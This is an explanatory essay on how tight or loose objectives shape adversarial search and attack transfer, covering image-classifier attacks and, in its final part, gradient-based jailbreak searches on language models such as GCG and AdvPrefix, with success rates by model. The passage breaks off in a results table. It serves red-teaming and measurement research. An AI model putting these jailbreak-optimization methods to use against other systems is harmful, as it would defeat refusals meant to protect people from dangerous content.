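# Tight and loose objectives in adversarial search, and how far their results generalize

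## What makes a search objective specific or loose

Adversarial search is the automated search for inputs that make an AI system fail. Engineers have run it on driving software in simulators, on image classifiers and, more recently, on language models, where the input is text and the failure may be a harmful answer. Developers use it to find weaknesses before other people do, a practice called red teaming. They may then train the system against what they found.

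Every adversarial search needs a rule for what counts as a failure, and the rule can be narrow or wide. Under a narrow rule, only one exact sentence counts, or one particular wrong label on a picture. A wide rule covers any harmful answer, or any behaviour that a reviewer would want to hear about. Searching with a wide rule sometimes finds more general failures, because the search isn't tied to an arbitrary detail, but whether it does depends on what the rule leaves out.

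### The parts of a search

An adversarial search consists of a model under test, a space of possible inputs, an objective, an optimizer and a judge. The objective is the quantity the search maximizes or minimizes, so it defines what counts as success. The optimizer proposes inputs and uses their scores to propose better ones. The judge, usually another model or a simple program, determines whether an output is a failure. The search can use the judge's score as its objective, but it often uses a different one because running a judge on whole answers at every step takes a lot of compute.

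The scheme is older than current language models. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes it for autonomous systems, which engineers test in simulation by looking for disturbances that make the system fail. According to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, the adversary may aim to find any disturbance that leads to a failure, find the most likely such disturbance, or estimate the probability of failure. The optimizer may come from ordinary optimization, path planning, reinforcement learning or importance sampling.

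Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define the parts of an adversarial search on language models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Their running example is jailbreaking, which is getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A jailbreaking method takes a system L₀, a set of prompts D₀ and a judge J₀, and returns a set of transformations, which are ways to rewrite a prompt. The experimenter then applies these transformations to prompts D, runs the results on a target system L, and scores the answers with a judge J. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that J counts as successful.

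The model, prompts and judge can each differ between the search and the test. L₀ is the source model, and transfer means that an attack succeeds on a model other than L₀. Both judges stand in for a true success criterion, s, which is an ideal verdict on whether an answer really is the undesirable behaviour. Experimenters' conclusions are about s, not J, though they generally have no direct access to s.

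*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes a hazard, a kind of harm such as a privacy violation, from an attack, the means of inducing it, such as role-play. It calls the original request the seed prompt and the transformed version the attack prompt. Tightness and looseness, as defined below, concern the output a search seeks. A search can therefore have a loose objective even if its attack prompts are very strange, and a tight one, such as eliciting one exact sentence, even if they are in fluent English.

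### Acceptance sets and a measure in bits

The acceptance set of an objective is the set of all outputs or behaviours that count as success. A tight objective has a small acceptance set, and a loose objective has a large one. If the search maximizes or minimizes a score with no fixed threshold, the acceptance set is everything that scores beyond the point where the experimenter would stop and declare success. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) contrasts most gradient-based jailbreak searches, which aim for an answer that begins with a predefined phrase, with its own objective, which accepts any unsafe answer, however worded.

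Counting the members of an acceptance set does not work as a measure of its size. Even the fixed-phrase objective accepts every possible continuation of the phrase, and there is no end of those. What one can compare is the share of ordinary outputs that each objective accepts. The working measure of specificity is therefore

specificity in bits = −log₂ (share of ordinary outputs that the objective accepts).

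Suppose each token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's ordinary output carries 3 bits, as if the model chose among eight equally likely continuations. A particular string of ten tokens then appears about once in 2³⁰ outputs, or once in a billion, so an objective that requires that string has 30 bits of specificity. An objective can instead use a rubric, which is a criterion in ordinary language that a judge applies. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 meets the rubric, the objective has about 10 bits of specificity. The 20-bit difference means the rubric's acceptance set is about a million times larger.

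The idea comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which proposed measuring an optimizer by how small a target it hits. Its score, in bits, is the number of times the set of possible outcomes must be halved to get down to the fraction at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates this against a default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be without the optimizer. A score of two bits then means that an outcome at least as good had a one in four chance of happening by default.

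The number of bits needed to specify a string depends on that default, and the 3 bits a token used above is an assumption. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) estimates that if all tokens were equally likely, fixing one would take about 16 bits, so the ten-token string would take 160. Real models are far more predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of choices per token and found that at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 in a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, to 1.2 in its aligned counterpart, or from roughly 3.6 bits to 0.3. If those rates held for ten tokens, a typical opening would take 36 bits to specify on the base model and under 3 on the aligned one. But the reduction applies only to what the aligned model would typically write. A sentence that it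 almost never writes can take far more than 36 bits, so the same target string may need few bits on one model and very many on another.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem. Another complaint there was that the measure ignores effort, since pressing one of two adjacent buttons is no harder than pressing the other, however rare the outcome. Both points are fair. The measure gives the size of a target, not the difficulty of hitting it, and is useful mainly for comparing two objectives on the same model with the same ordinary prompts. There is some evidence that smaller targets are harder to hit. In experiments that altered a model's internal activations directly, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* found that an attacker had to control between 15 and 25 bits of input for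 every bit of output, across one family of models.

Tight objectives require many bits, but people use them because they are easy to compute. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses three scores for how likely a query is to draw dangerous instructions from a model. The first is the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes a single pass through the model to compute but may be a poor measure of how often the model is useful to a wrongdoer. The second is the probability of one telling keyword, given the words that precede it in that output. It is just as easy to compute and comes out higher, but it assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. The third involves sampling many answers and checking each for useful content, which comes closest to measuring the risk of interest but takes a lot of computation.

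### Correctness, number of goals and strictness of scoring

A loose objective can still be incorrect. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) call an objective overconstrained when it rejects many real failures, and misspecified when it accepts outputs that are not real failures. Their ideal objective is the model's total probability of giving any response that a correct judge would accept, but nobody can compute it because there are combinatorially many such responses. Substitutes can be both overconstrained and misspecified. Zhu and colleagues found that the usual fixed opening phrase has both problems, because many harmful answers begin some other way and many answers that begin with the phrase turn out to be harmless.

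Loosening an objective fixes overconstraint if the additional outputs it accepts are real failures. It does not fix misspecification and may well make it worse. A tight objective can also be misspecified. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise and few ordinary responses satisfy it, but it has nothing to do with safety.

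Misspecification also becomes more harmful as the search gets stronger. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) shows this outside language models, using a planner that searches for action sequences with a low cost as predicted by a world model (a learned simulator). Longer searches cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on three tasks. On one of them, the true success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, as the planner increasingly settled on plans that had a low predicted cost but did not work.

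A search may have one goal, such as an answer to one particular question, or hundreds, and the objective for each goal may be tight or loose. The rule for combining goals also affects how tight the whole search is. Suppose each of 20 goals requires 10 bits. If an output has to meet only one of them, and no output meets two, the share of accepted outputs rises twentyfold and the requirement falls to between 5 and 6 bits. If a single attack must succeed at all 20, and the answers are independent of one another, the requirements add up to 200 bits. A "universal" attack must work on every question in a set, so a long list of goals can make the search tighter.

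Experimenters also choose how strictly to score the final results. They make this choice separately from the search, and lenient scoring can make a tight search look productive. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another on the same model. The first method sampled 392 answers per prompt and used a scoring model to pick the best, while the second sampled only one. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them cannot show which method is better.

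Errors by the judge distort the rate in a way that is easy to write down. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts. For one answer per prompt, the expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between them. The distortion is worst when real failures are rare. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 attacks by hand and found that common judges gave one model a failure rate of nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. By the formula, a judge that catches every real failure would produce a rate that high if it wrongly counted a third of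 the harmless answers as failures.

### Four kinds of generalization

People say that an attack "generalizes" in several senses, and success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others.

A result may generalize to new models, which is called transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) defines transfer for classifiers one input at a time. Transfer is targeted if the second model gives the same wrong label as the source model, and non-targeted if it gives any wrong label. A test of transfer therefore has its own acceptance set, and one should check the size of that set before comparing two transfer rates. The terms match those for attacks, where a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong output and an untargeted attack seeks any wrong output.

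A search result may generalize to new inputs, meaning that inputs the search never tried achieve the same goal on the same model. A string that works only when copied exactly is a much smaller discovery than a way of asking that works in most wordings.

An attack may generalize to new goals, succeeding on requests it was not developed on. Experiments often measure this together with transfer to new models. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimized attacks on 20 questions and tested them on 200, using the source model and seven other models. The success rate on the other seven depends on both the new questions and the new models, so a low rate can't be attributed to one or the other.

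Last, test results may not carry over to real use, because real users ask different things from testers and send far more queries. Jones and colleagues focus on the number of queries. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. If each of n queries draws one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If p is one in 100,000 for every query, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing the failure, while a million queries in deployment are almost certain to show it. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Their misuse forecasts from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries in 86% of cases. A tight objective adds another error, because the probability of one exact harmful sentence can only understate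 the probability of the behaviour.

### A worked example

Yang and colleagues describe transfer using three sets of inputs: all those that make model A fail, the smaller set that a given objective lets the search reach, and those that make both A and model B fail. An attack transfers well when most of the inputs the search can reach also make B fail.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so an objective that accepts certain answers also accepts the prompts that produce them. Models A and B each fail on 100 prompts, including 60 on which both fail. The search runs only on A and is equally likely to return any prompt that its objective accepts.

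| Objective of the search on A | Prompts it accepts | Specificity | Real failures of A | Also failures of B | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: every failure of A | 100 | 3.3 bits | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Tight: ten of A's failures, at random | 10 | 6.6 bits | 10 | 6 on average | 60% |
| Tight: ten that favour A's quirks | 10 | 6.6 bits | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Misspecified: a bad proxy | 400 | 1.3 bits | 100 | 60 | 15% |

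The loose objective and the random tight one transfer equally well. Discarding nine tenths of A's failures doesn't reduce transfer if the choice of which to keep has nothing to do with A. It does reduce coverage, since the search can now find only ten failures instead of 100, and it makes the result noisier. The quirky constraint is as tight as the random one but transfers only a third as well. It might, for example, require a phrase that A happens to favour and B does not. Chance would rarely produce transfer this low, since a random ten would contain two or fewer of the shared failures less than once in a hundred draws.

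The bad proxy is the loosest objective in the table and has the worst transfer. It accepts all of A's failures, but also 300 prompts that are failures of neither model, and these outnumber the real failures. Checking the results with a good judge at the end would remove the 300 and bring the transfer rate back to 60%. With a poor judge that shares the proxy's mistakes, they would be counted as failures of A, and the search would look very successful on A.

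How realistic is an overlap of 60? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share of cases on which both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model fails on 10% of the 1,000 prompts and their failures are uncorrelated, ten prompts would defeat both, and attacks on A would transfer at 10%, the same rate as prompts picked at random. At most, 100 prompts could defeat both models. An overlap of 60 requires a correlation of about 0.56. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true and found an average correlation of 0.25 between errors in their text answers. That correlation would produce about 33 shared failures in this example. Judging claims is different from resisting attacks, but an overlap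 of 60 looks high.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a different 60% figure that is easily confused with this one. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. This figure measures how often shared failures agree in content, which is more relevant to targeted transfer. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors.

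The example makes loose objectives look better than they are in practice, because real optimizers return the solutions that are easiest to reach rather than picking evenly from the acceptance set. This can lead to mode collapse, where a search settles on one kind of solution although others exist. If the ten quirky prompts are the easiest to reach, a search with the loose objective may return those ten, which would still transfer at 20%.

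Constraints do not always reduce transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 models, with ten answers to each prompt from each model, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. A prompt was more likely to work on a second model if its average score over the ten answers was high on the first, and if the two models represented harmless text in similar ways. So an objective that keeps only A's ten strongest failures might draw all ten from the overlap. It would then be as tight as the quirky objective and transfer at 100%.

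The effect of loosening an objective on transfer depends on how the failures it adds compare with those already included. Dropping the quirky constraint adds 90 prompts, of which 58 (64%) also defeat B, compared with 20% of the original prompts, so transfer rises. Dropping the random constraint adds 90 prompts, of which 54 defeat B, the same 60% as before, so transfer doesn't change. Dropping the strength requirement adds 90 prompts, of which only 50 defeat B, so transfer falls from 100% to 60%. Loosening an objective improves transfer only when the dropped constraint was tied to one model, which no one can determine by examining that model alone.

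## Image classifiers: a chosen wrong label or any wrong label

Image classifiers allow the cleanest comparison of tight and loose objectives, because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier picks the attacker's chosen label, such as "sea lion" for a photograph of a pug, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels.

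### Two losses and two kinds of transfer

A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities and outputs the most probable label. Suppose a picture has the correct label y and the attacker wants the label t. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, altered the picture step by step to minimize one of two losses:

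untargeted loss = −log(1 − p_y)

targeted loss = −log p_t

Here p_y and p_t are the probabilities of the correct label and the target label on the altered picture. The full formulas also penalize distance from the original picture, but Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero and controlled the distance through the step size. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, 1 − p_y is the combined probability of the 999 wrong labels. Each loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability of its acceptance set, a probability that can't practically be computed for harmful text.

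Katzir and Elovici give formulas for the two kinds of transfer, where S is the source model, T the second model, x the original picture and x* the altered one.

untargeted transfer: S(x*) ≠ S(x) and T(x*) ≠ T(x)

targeted transfer: T(x*) ≠ T(x) and T(x*) = S(x*)

If both models label the original correctly, every case of targeted transfer is also a case of untargeted transfer, so the targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted rate on the same set of pictures. Most published comparisons are between the targeted rate of a targeted attack and the untargeted rate of an untargeted attack, which mixes the effect of the search with the effect of stricter scoring.

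### Early results on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: three sizes of one design (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152) and two others, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 pictures that all five labelled correctly and assigned each a target label very different in meaning from the true one. They then altered the pictures to make one classifier give either any wrong label (untargeted) or the target label (targeted), and tested the results on the other four. Averaged over the 20 ordered pairs, the second classifier mislabelled about 80% of the untargeted pictures. The attacked classifier gave every targeted picture its target label, but the second classifier did so for only 1.6% of them. Larger alterations did not improve this rate. Counting the target label anywhere in the second classifier's top five raised the best rate for any pair to only 10%.

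To fix this, they attacked an ensemble of several models at once. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target label's average probability across four classifiers, and they tested the attack on the fifth.

| Attack | Models in the search | Average pixel change (scale of 0 to 255) | Success on a model outside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | One | About 23 | 61–95% |
| Targeted | One | About 23 | 0–4% |
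| Untargeted | Four | About 17 | 94–100% |
| Targeted | Four | About 30 | 11–46% |

The targeted ensemble attack altered the pictures more than the single-model attack. But larger alterations had not helped the single-model attack, so most of the gain probably comes from the extra models. An ensemble keeps the same goal but adds the constraint that the picture must work on most of the four models. This tighter search keeps the failures that several models share, as in the earlier overlap example, and it transfers better.

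*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared how often targeted and untargeted attacks transfer between 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven design families, or 306 ordered pairs. Untargeted attacks transferred far more often, even though a targeted attack counted as transferred if the target label appeared anywhere in the second model's top five. The rates include attacks that had already failed on the source model. This matters for the simplest attack, which takes a single step and reached its target on the source model less than 3% of the time. It doesn't explain the gap for the iterative attack, which nearly always succeeded on the source model.

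The untargeted attacks were not very general either. Iterative ones transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths, and within the DenseNet and VGG families, but often did much worse on other architectures. Even when any wrong label counted as success, the search still found failures specific to one family.

### Scoring both attacks alike

One way to separate search from scoring is to score the pictures from a targeted attack twice, once for any wrong label and once for the chosen one. Liu and colleagues did this with Clarifai, a commercial classifier whose model, training data and label list they did not know. Of the pictures made by a targeted attack on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the true one, but only 2% received a label close to the target. For pictures from the ensemble attack, the figures were 76% and 18%. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and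 Simplicity*, ran a similar test on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels. Their best attack removed the true label from the list for 51% of pictures and put the target label on it for 18%.

So strict scoring alone can shrink the success rate of the same pictures by a factor of three to almost thirty. We can't calculate exactly how much the targeted search itself lowers the rate, because Liu and colleagues report only that most of their untargeted pictures fooled Clarifai. The reduction is at most 43 percentage points for the VGG-16 pictures and 24 for the ensemble's, compared with a gap of almost 80 points in their main experiment. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) follows a better practice and reports both the chosen-label and any-wrong-label rates for the same targeted pictures, each as a share of those that had worked on the source model.

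The choice of target label also strongly affects transfer. Zhao and colleagues ranked all 1,000 labels by the probability the model gave them on the original picture, then tried targets from different points in the ranking. With the targeted loss above, attacks aimed at the second-ranked label transferred 90% of the time, and attacks aimed at the last-ranked label 25%. The acceptance set contains exactly one label in both cases, but the model is already close to predicting the second-ranked label, so that label takes few bits to specify, while the last-ranked label takes many.

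Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, set a still tighter goal. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten labels, they prescribed the order of the k most probable labels, for example car first, bird second and frog third. The score was the share of the k positions that matched, so chance is 10% for every k and the scoring is no stricter for longer lists. The score stayed above 95% on the source model, a ResNet18, but on a ResNet50 it fell from over 30% at k = 1 to nearly 10% as k grew.

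Olivier and colleagues conclude that more targeted attacks transfer worse. But their result is an average over all k positions, so it could also mean that the added labels failed to transfer without making the first label transfer less often. If the first label still transferred 30% of the time and the other nine positions matched only by chance, the average at k = 10 would be 12%, close to what they found.

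Olivier and colleagues propose that a more precise goal depends on more of the features a model has learned, and that an attack transfers only if the second model has learned them too. They tested this on speech recognition, where the target is a whole sentence. Earlier experiments by Abdullah and colleagues had found no word-level transfer between older recognizers, even when the two models differed only in their random starting point. When Olivier and colleagues required only that the transcript start with the word "But", 18% of attacks transferred between small recognizers that differed only in random seed.

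Newer speech recognizers first learn to predict hidden parts of unlabelled audio, which should give them more features in common. On six such models that weren't used in the search, the adversarial recordings produced 50–81% of the words in the target sentence. On four recognizers without this training, the same recordings produced only 6–8% of the target words but still corrupted 63–91% of the correct transcript. An exact sentence is a far tighter objective than a label, but it transferred well when the models were similar enough.

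### Overfitting, or too few steps?

Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred better when the search ran longer. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, targeted transfer rose from 27% after 20 steps to 43% after 300. Earlier experiments had typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer, as was usual for untargeted attacks. Su and colleagues found that untargeted iterative attacks transferred better after fewer steps. Researchers often blame poor targeted transfer on overfitting, in which the search exploits details of the source model that other models lack. Overfitting alone doesn't explain Zhao and colleagues' result, because it should make transfer worse as the search runs longer.

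The usual loss was also holding the search back. Let z_t be the logit of the target label. The slope of the targeted loss with respect to z_t is

p_t − 1,

which approaches zero as p_t approaches 1. Once the source model is confident in the target label, the search almost stops, even if the label is still improbable on other models. Zhao and colleagues replaced the loss with −z_t, whose slope is always −1. After 300 steps, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 reached 72.5%, with the goal as specific as before. Results for other pairs were much weaker. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 the new loss raised the rate only from 4% to 9%, and attacks developed on Inception-v3 barely transferred at all.

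Overfitting is still part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues randomly resized and padded the picture at each step, which keeps the search from relying on exact pixel positions. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that a plain attack with the −z_t loss, without such measures, transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 only 0.1% of the time after both 100 and 400 steps. The best combination of measures against overfitting reached 19.6%. Olivier and colleagues saw the same effect in speech. When they stopped randomly disabling parts of the source model during the search, the attack on that model converged faster but no longer transferred at all. Extra steps seem to help a targeted attack only if something keeps it from exploiting the source model's peculiarities.

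*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) argues instead that targeted attacks fail because they rely on the boundaries between classes, which vary from model to model. Its method trains a generator, a network that produces an alteration for any picture it receives. The training makes the distribution of the source model's outputs on the altered pictures match that of its outputs on 1,300 real pictures of the target class. It also matches how similar the pictures are to one another, and does the same with rotated, cropped and recoloured copies.

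The tests used ten target labels, with 49,950 pictures for each. With ResNet-50 as the source, the generator's attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 19% for the best earlier attack that optimized each picture separately. With four ResNets as sources, the generator's success rate rose to 94%.

Zhao and colleagues later compared the generator with their simple attack under the same limit on pixel changes. With one source model, the generator was slightly ahead on DenseNet-121, at 80% to 76%. With four, the simple attack was ahead, at 99% to 93%, and under a stricter limit its lead was 93% to 63%. The simple attack uses only the source model's logit for the target label, so reliance on class boundaries can't be the obstacle to targeted transfer.

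Later work has kept the single target and improved the search further. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes the alteration after the main search. With the ordinary targeted loss, 50% of attacks then transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, up from 11%. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still lists vanishing gradients among the particular difficulties of targeted attacks.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks six commercial models that take both pictures and text, including GPT-5.4, by altering a source picture towards a chosen target picture. Average success rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then was 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. The near-zero rates of 2016 were mostly due to the search methods of the time.

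### Altering pixels or internal representations

A universal perturbation is one alteration that works on many pictures, so it tests whether an attack generalizes to new inputs. Zhao and colleagues made one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels by running their simple attack on a plain grey image, then added each to 1,000 photographs. When the same model was used for the search and the test, VGG-16 gave the photographs the target label 66% of the time, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 about 22%, and Inception-v3 5%.

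When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on how much an image could be altered, the altered images visibly resembled the target class. They infer that targeted attacks transfer between models by using meaningful features that different models learn and people recognize, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing fragile features. If so, a tight goal can sometimes push a search towards more general features, because there are few other ways to produce the same specific label on several models.

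Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, kept the goal fixed and varied where the search acts. An attack can alter the input, such as the pixels of a picture, or it can alter the representation, the list of numbers that a layer inside the network computes from the input. They begin with a proof about two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) with H numbers and multiplies it by a list of weights w:

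f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the outputs are identical for every input. If an attacker adds δ to the input, both networks therefore change their output by the same amount, and the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker adds δ to the representation instead, the outputs change by different amounts:

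first network: w · δ

second network: w · (Qδ)

The two effects are equal for every δ only if Q leaves the output weights unchanged (wᵀQ = wᵀ). Suppose that Q is a random rotation or reflection and that δ is the strongest attack of its size on the first network, which means it points along w. Let R be the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first. R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, with mean 0 and variance 1/H. Half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. The average size of R is about √(2/(πH)), or 3.5% for a representation of 512 numbers. Strong transfer is very unlikely, since

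P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

With H = 512, the chance of keeping even a fifth of the effect in either direction is below one in 10,000.

The proof assumes that the networks compute the same function, and perfect transfer through the input follows directly from that assumption. Two separately trained networks never compute exactly the same function. Their representations may also differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

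They therefore trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, each about 95% accurate. They took 20 pictures of one class and searched for a universal perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to a chosen different class. The search used one, three, five or seven of the networks. It altered either the pixels or the representation at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and the largest permitted change to any value ranged from 0.25 to 1. An attack succeeded only if the network gave the chosen label, so the goal and the scoring were the same in every setting.

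Pixel perturbations and perturbations of the representations both worked on the networks used in the search. On the remaining networks, pixel perturbations did about as well or slightly worse. Perturbations of the representations had little or no effect on those networks, apart from occasional partial success at layer 1, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. Allowing a larger change made the attacks stronger on the source networks but didn't improve transfer. Adding source networks didn't improve transfer either, whereas Liu and colleagues found a large gain from using an ensemble. The lack of improvement makes sense for attacks on the representations if each network arranges its representation in its own way, because a direction that works in seven networks may then have no effect in an eighth.

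The design favours the pixel attacks because all ten networks share one architecture and the permitted changes were large. If the bounds refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, even the smallest is four times the usual limit in the ImageNet experiments above, which is enough to add visible traces of the target class to the picture. The contrast with the internal attacks is still informative, because those also succeeded on their source networks but then failed on near-identical ones. The same tight goal transferred almost fully or hardly at all depending on the layer at which the search acted, so where a search acts can matter as much as how specific its goal is.

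Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They optimized 80 artificial input vectors, which correspond to no words, to make a model comply with harmful requests. The vectors mostly had no effect on other models, even those with representations of the same size. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model at different stages of further training. Any two of these versions had representations with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Internal attacks can therefore transfer if the models' representations are similar.

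Models that accept pictures as well as text are harder to classify. In the kind Gupta and colleagues tested, an added component converts picture features into internal inputs for a language model, and this conversion differs from model to model. They argue that a picture therefore acts more like an internal perturbation than ordinary input, which would explain why jailbreak pictures did not transfer in two earlier studies. Text attacks developed on two such models succeeded on others at rates from 0% to 100%. When the team skipped the conversion and optimized the internal inputs directly against the language model, those attacks also transferred.

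The explanation covers universal pictures that override a model's refusals on any request. Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers have transferred pictures with narrower goals. The high success rates on commercial models in 2026 came from attacks that each had a single target picture. Poor transfer also matters less when developers perturb a model's internal representations to train that same model, since the perturbation only has to work on that model.

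## Jailbreak searches: a fixed opening phrase or any harmful answer

Jailbreak searches on a language model, like attacks on a classifier, can use a tight or a loose objective. A loose objective, which accepts any harmful answer, is much harder to compute because harmful answers are too varied to list and a judge may have to read hundreds of tokens of each one. Early automated searches avoided this problem by targeting one short opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it.

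In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly changes the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply with the fixed opening phrase. They hoped that a model that had begun to agree would go on to answer. Most later gradient-based searches kept this objective, even when they changed the optimizer.

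### Three losses

Let q be the request, x the added text and a₁…aₖ the k tokens of the fixed opening a. The loss that GCG minimizes is

L_fixed = −log p(a | q, x) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | q, x, a₁…aᵢ₋₁)

One pass through the model gives every term of the fixed-phrase objective, so the search doesn't have to sample answers. Zhu and colleagues defend phrase targets because checking that a model nearly always writes one known phrase takes far less computation than estimating how often it writes any of a huge number of acceptable answers.

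The ideal loss covers the set Y of all answers that a correct judge would count as harmful:

L_ideal = −log Σ p(y | q, x), summed over every answer y in Y

This has the same form as the untargeted loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability of the acceptance set. A compromise is to accept any opening from a short list A:

L_several = −log Σ p(a | q, x), summed over every opening a in A

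L_several adds the openings' probabilities before taking the logarithm, so it is low when the model almost always writes one of them. Suppose the model writes one listed opening with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.01. L_several is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. Adding up a separate loss for each opening would give about 4.6 and would push the search to make both openings likely at once, although each answer can have only one.

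The probability of an opening phrase is the total probability of all answers that begin with it, including harmless ones, so L_fixed is misspecified as well as overconstrained.

### Failures at near-zero loss

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the usual opening on 50 very harmful requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2). They labelled all 800 answers by hand and counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of attempts failed on each model.

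Llama-2 and Gemma-2 failed in different ways, according to an automated judge that Zhu and colleagues built afterwards. Llama-2 refused outright in 72% of attempts. Gemma-2 refused in only 4%, but 17% of its answers were incomplete and 68% were unfaithful, meaning off topic, vague or unrealistic. In one unfaithful answer to a request about planting a bomb on a plane, the model opened with the required phrase and then gave gardening advice about explosive seeds.

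Lowering the loss further did not fix these failures. As the loss approached zero, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the opening into the model's answer, which sets the loss to zero by definition, and let the model continue. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not significantly higher than with GCG, so even a perfect optimizer would have failed with this objective. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to correct themselves after this particular opening.

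The fixed opening also makes the search harder than necessary. Llama-3 usually starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", the first word of the standard target. When Zhu and colleagues changed the target to match the model's usual opening, the search reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

### Choosing a better opening

Their own objective, AdvPrefix, chooses openings separately for each model and request, using two criteria. One is how probable the opening is before the search begins. The other is how often the model goes on to give a harmful answer once the opening is in place. The two are closely related to the ideal loss, because

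P(harmful answer that begins with a) = P(a) × P(harmful answer, given a)

and the ideal objective adds up this product over all possible openings. AdvPrefix scores each opening by a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two factors, with far more weight on P(harmful answer, given a). That makes sense for a strong search, which can raise P(a) by itself.

The table shows how often GCG succeeded with each objective when the added text was 20 tokens long.

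| Model | Usual opening | One chosen opening | Any of four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama-3 | 13% | 55% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1 | 17% | 45% | 60% |
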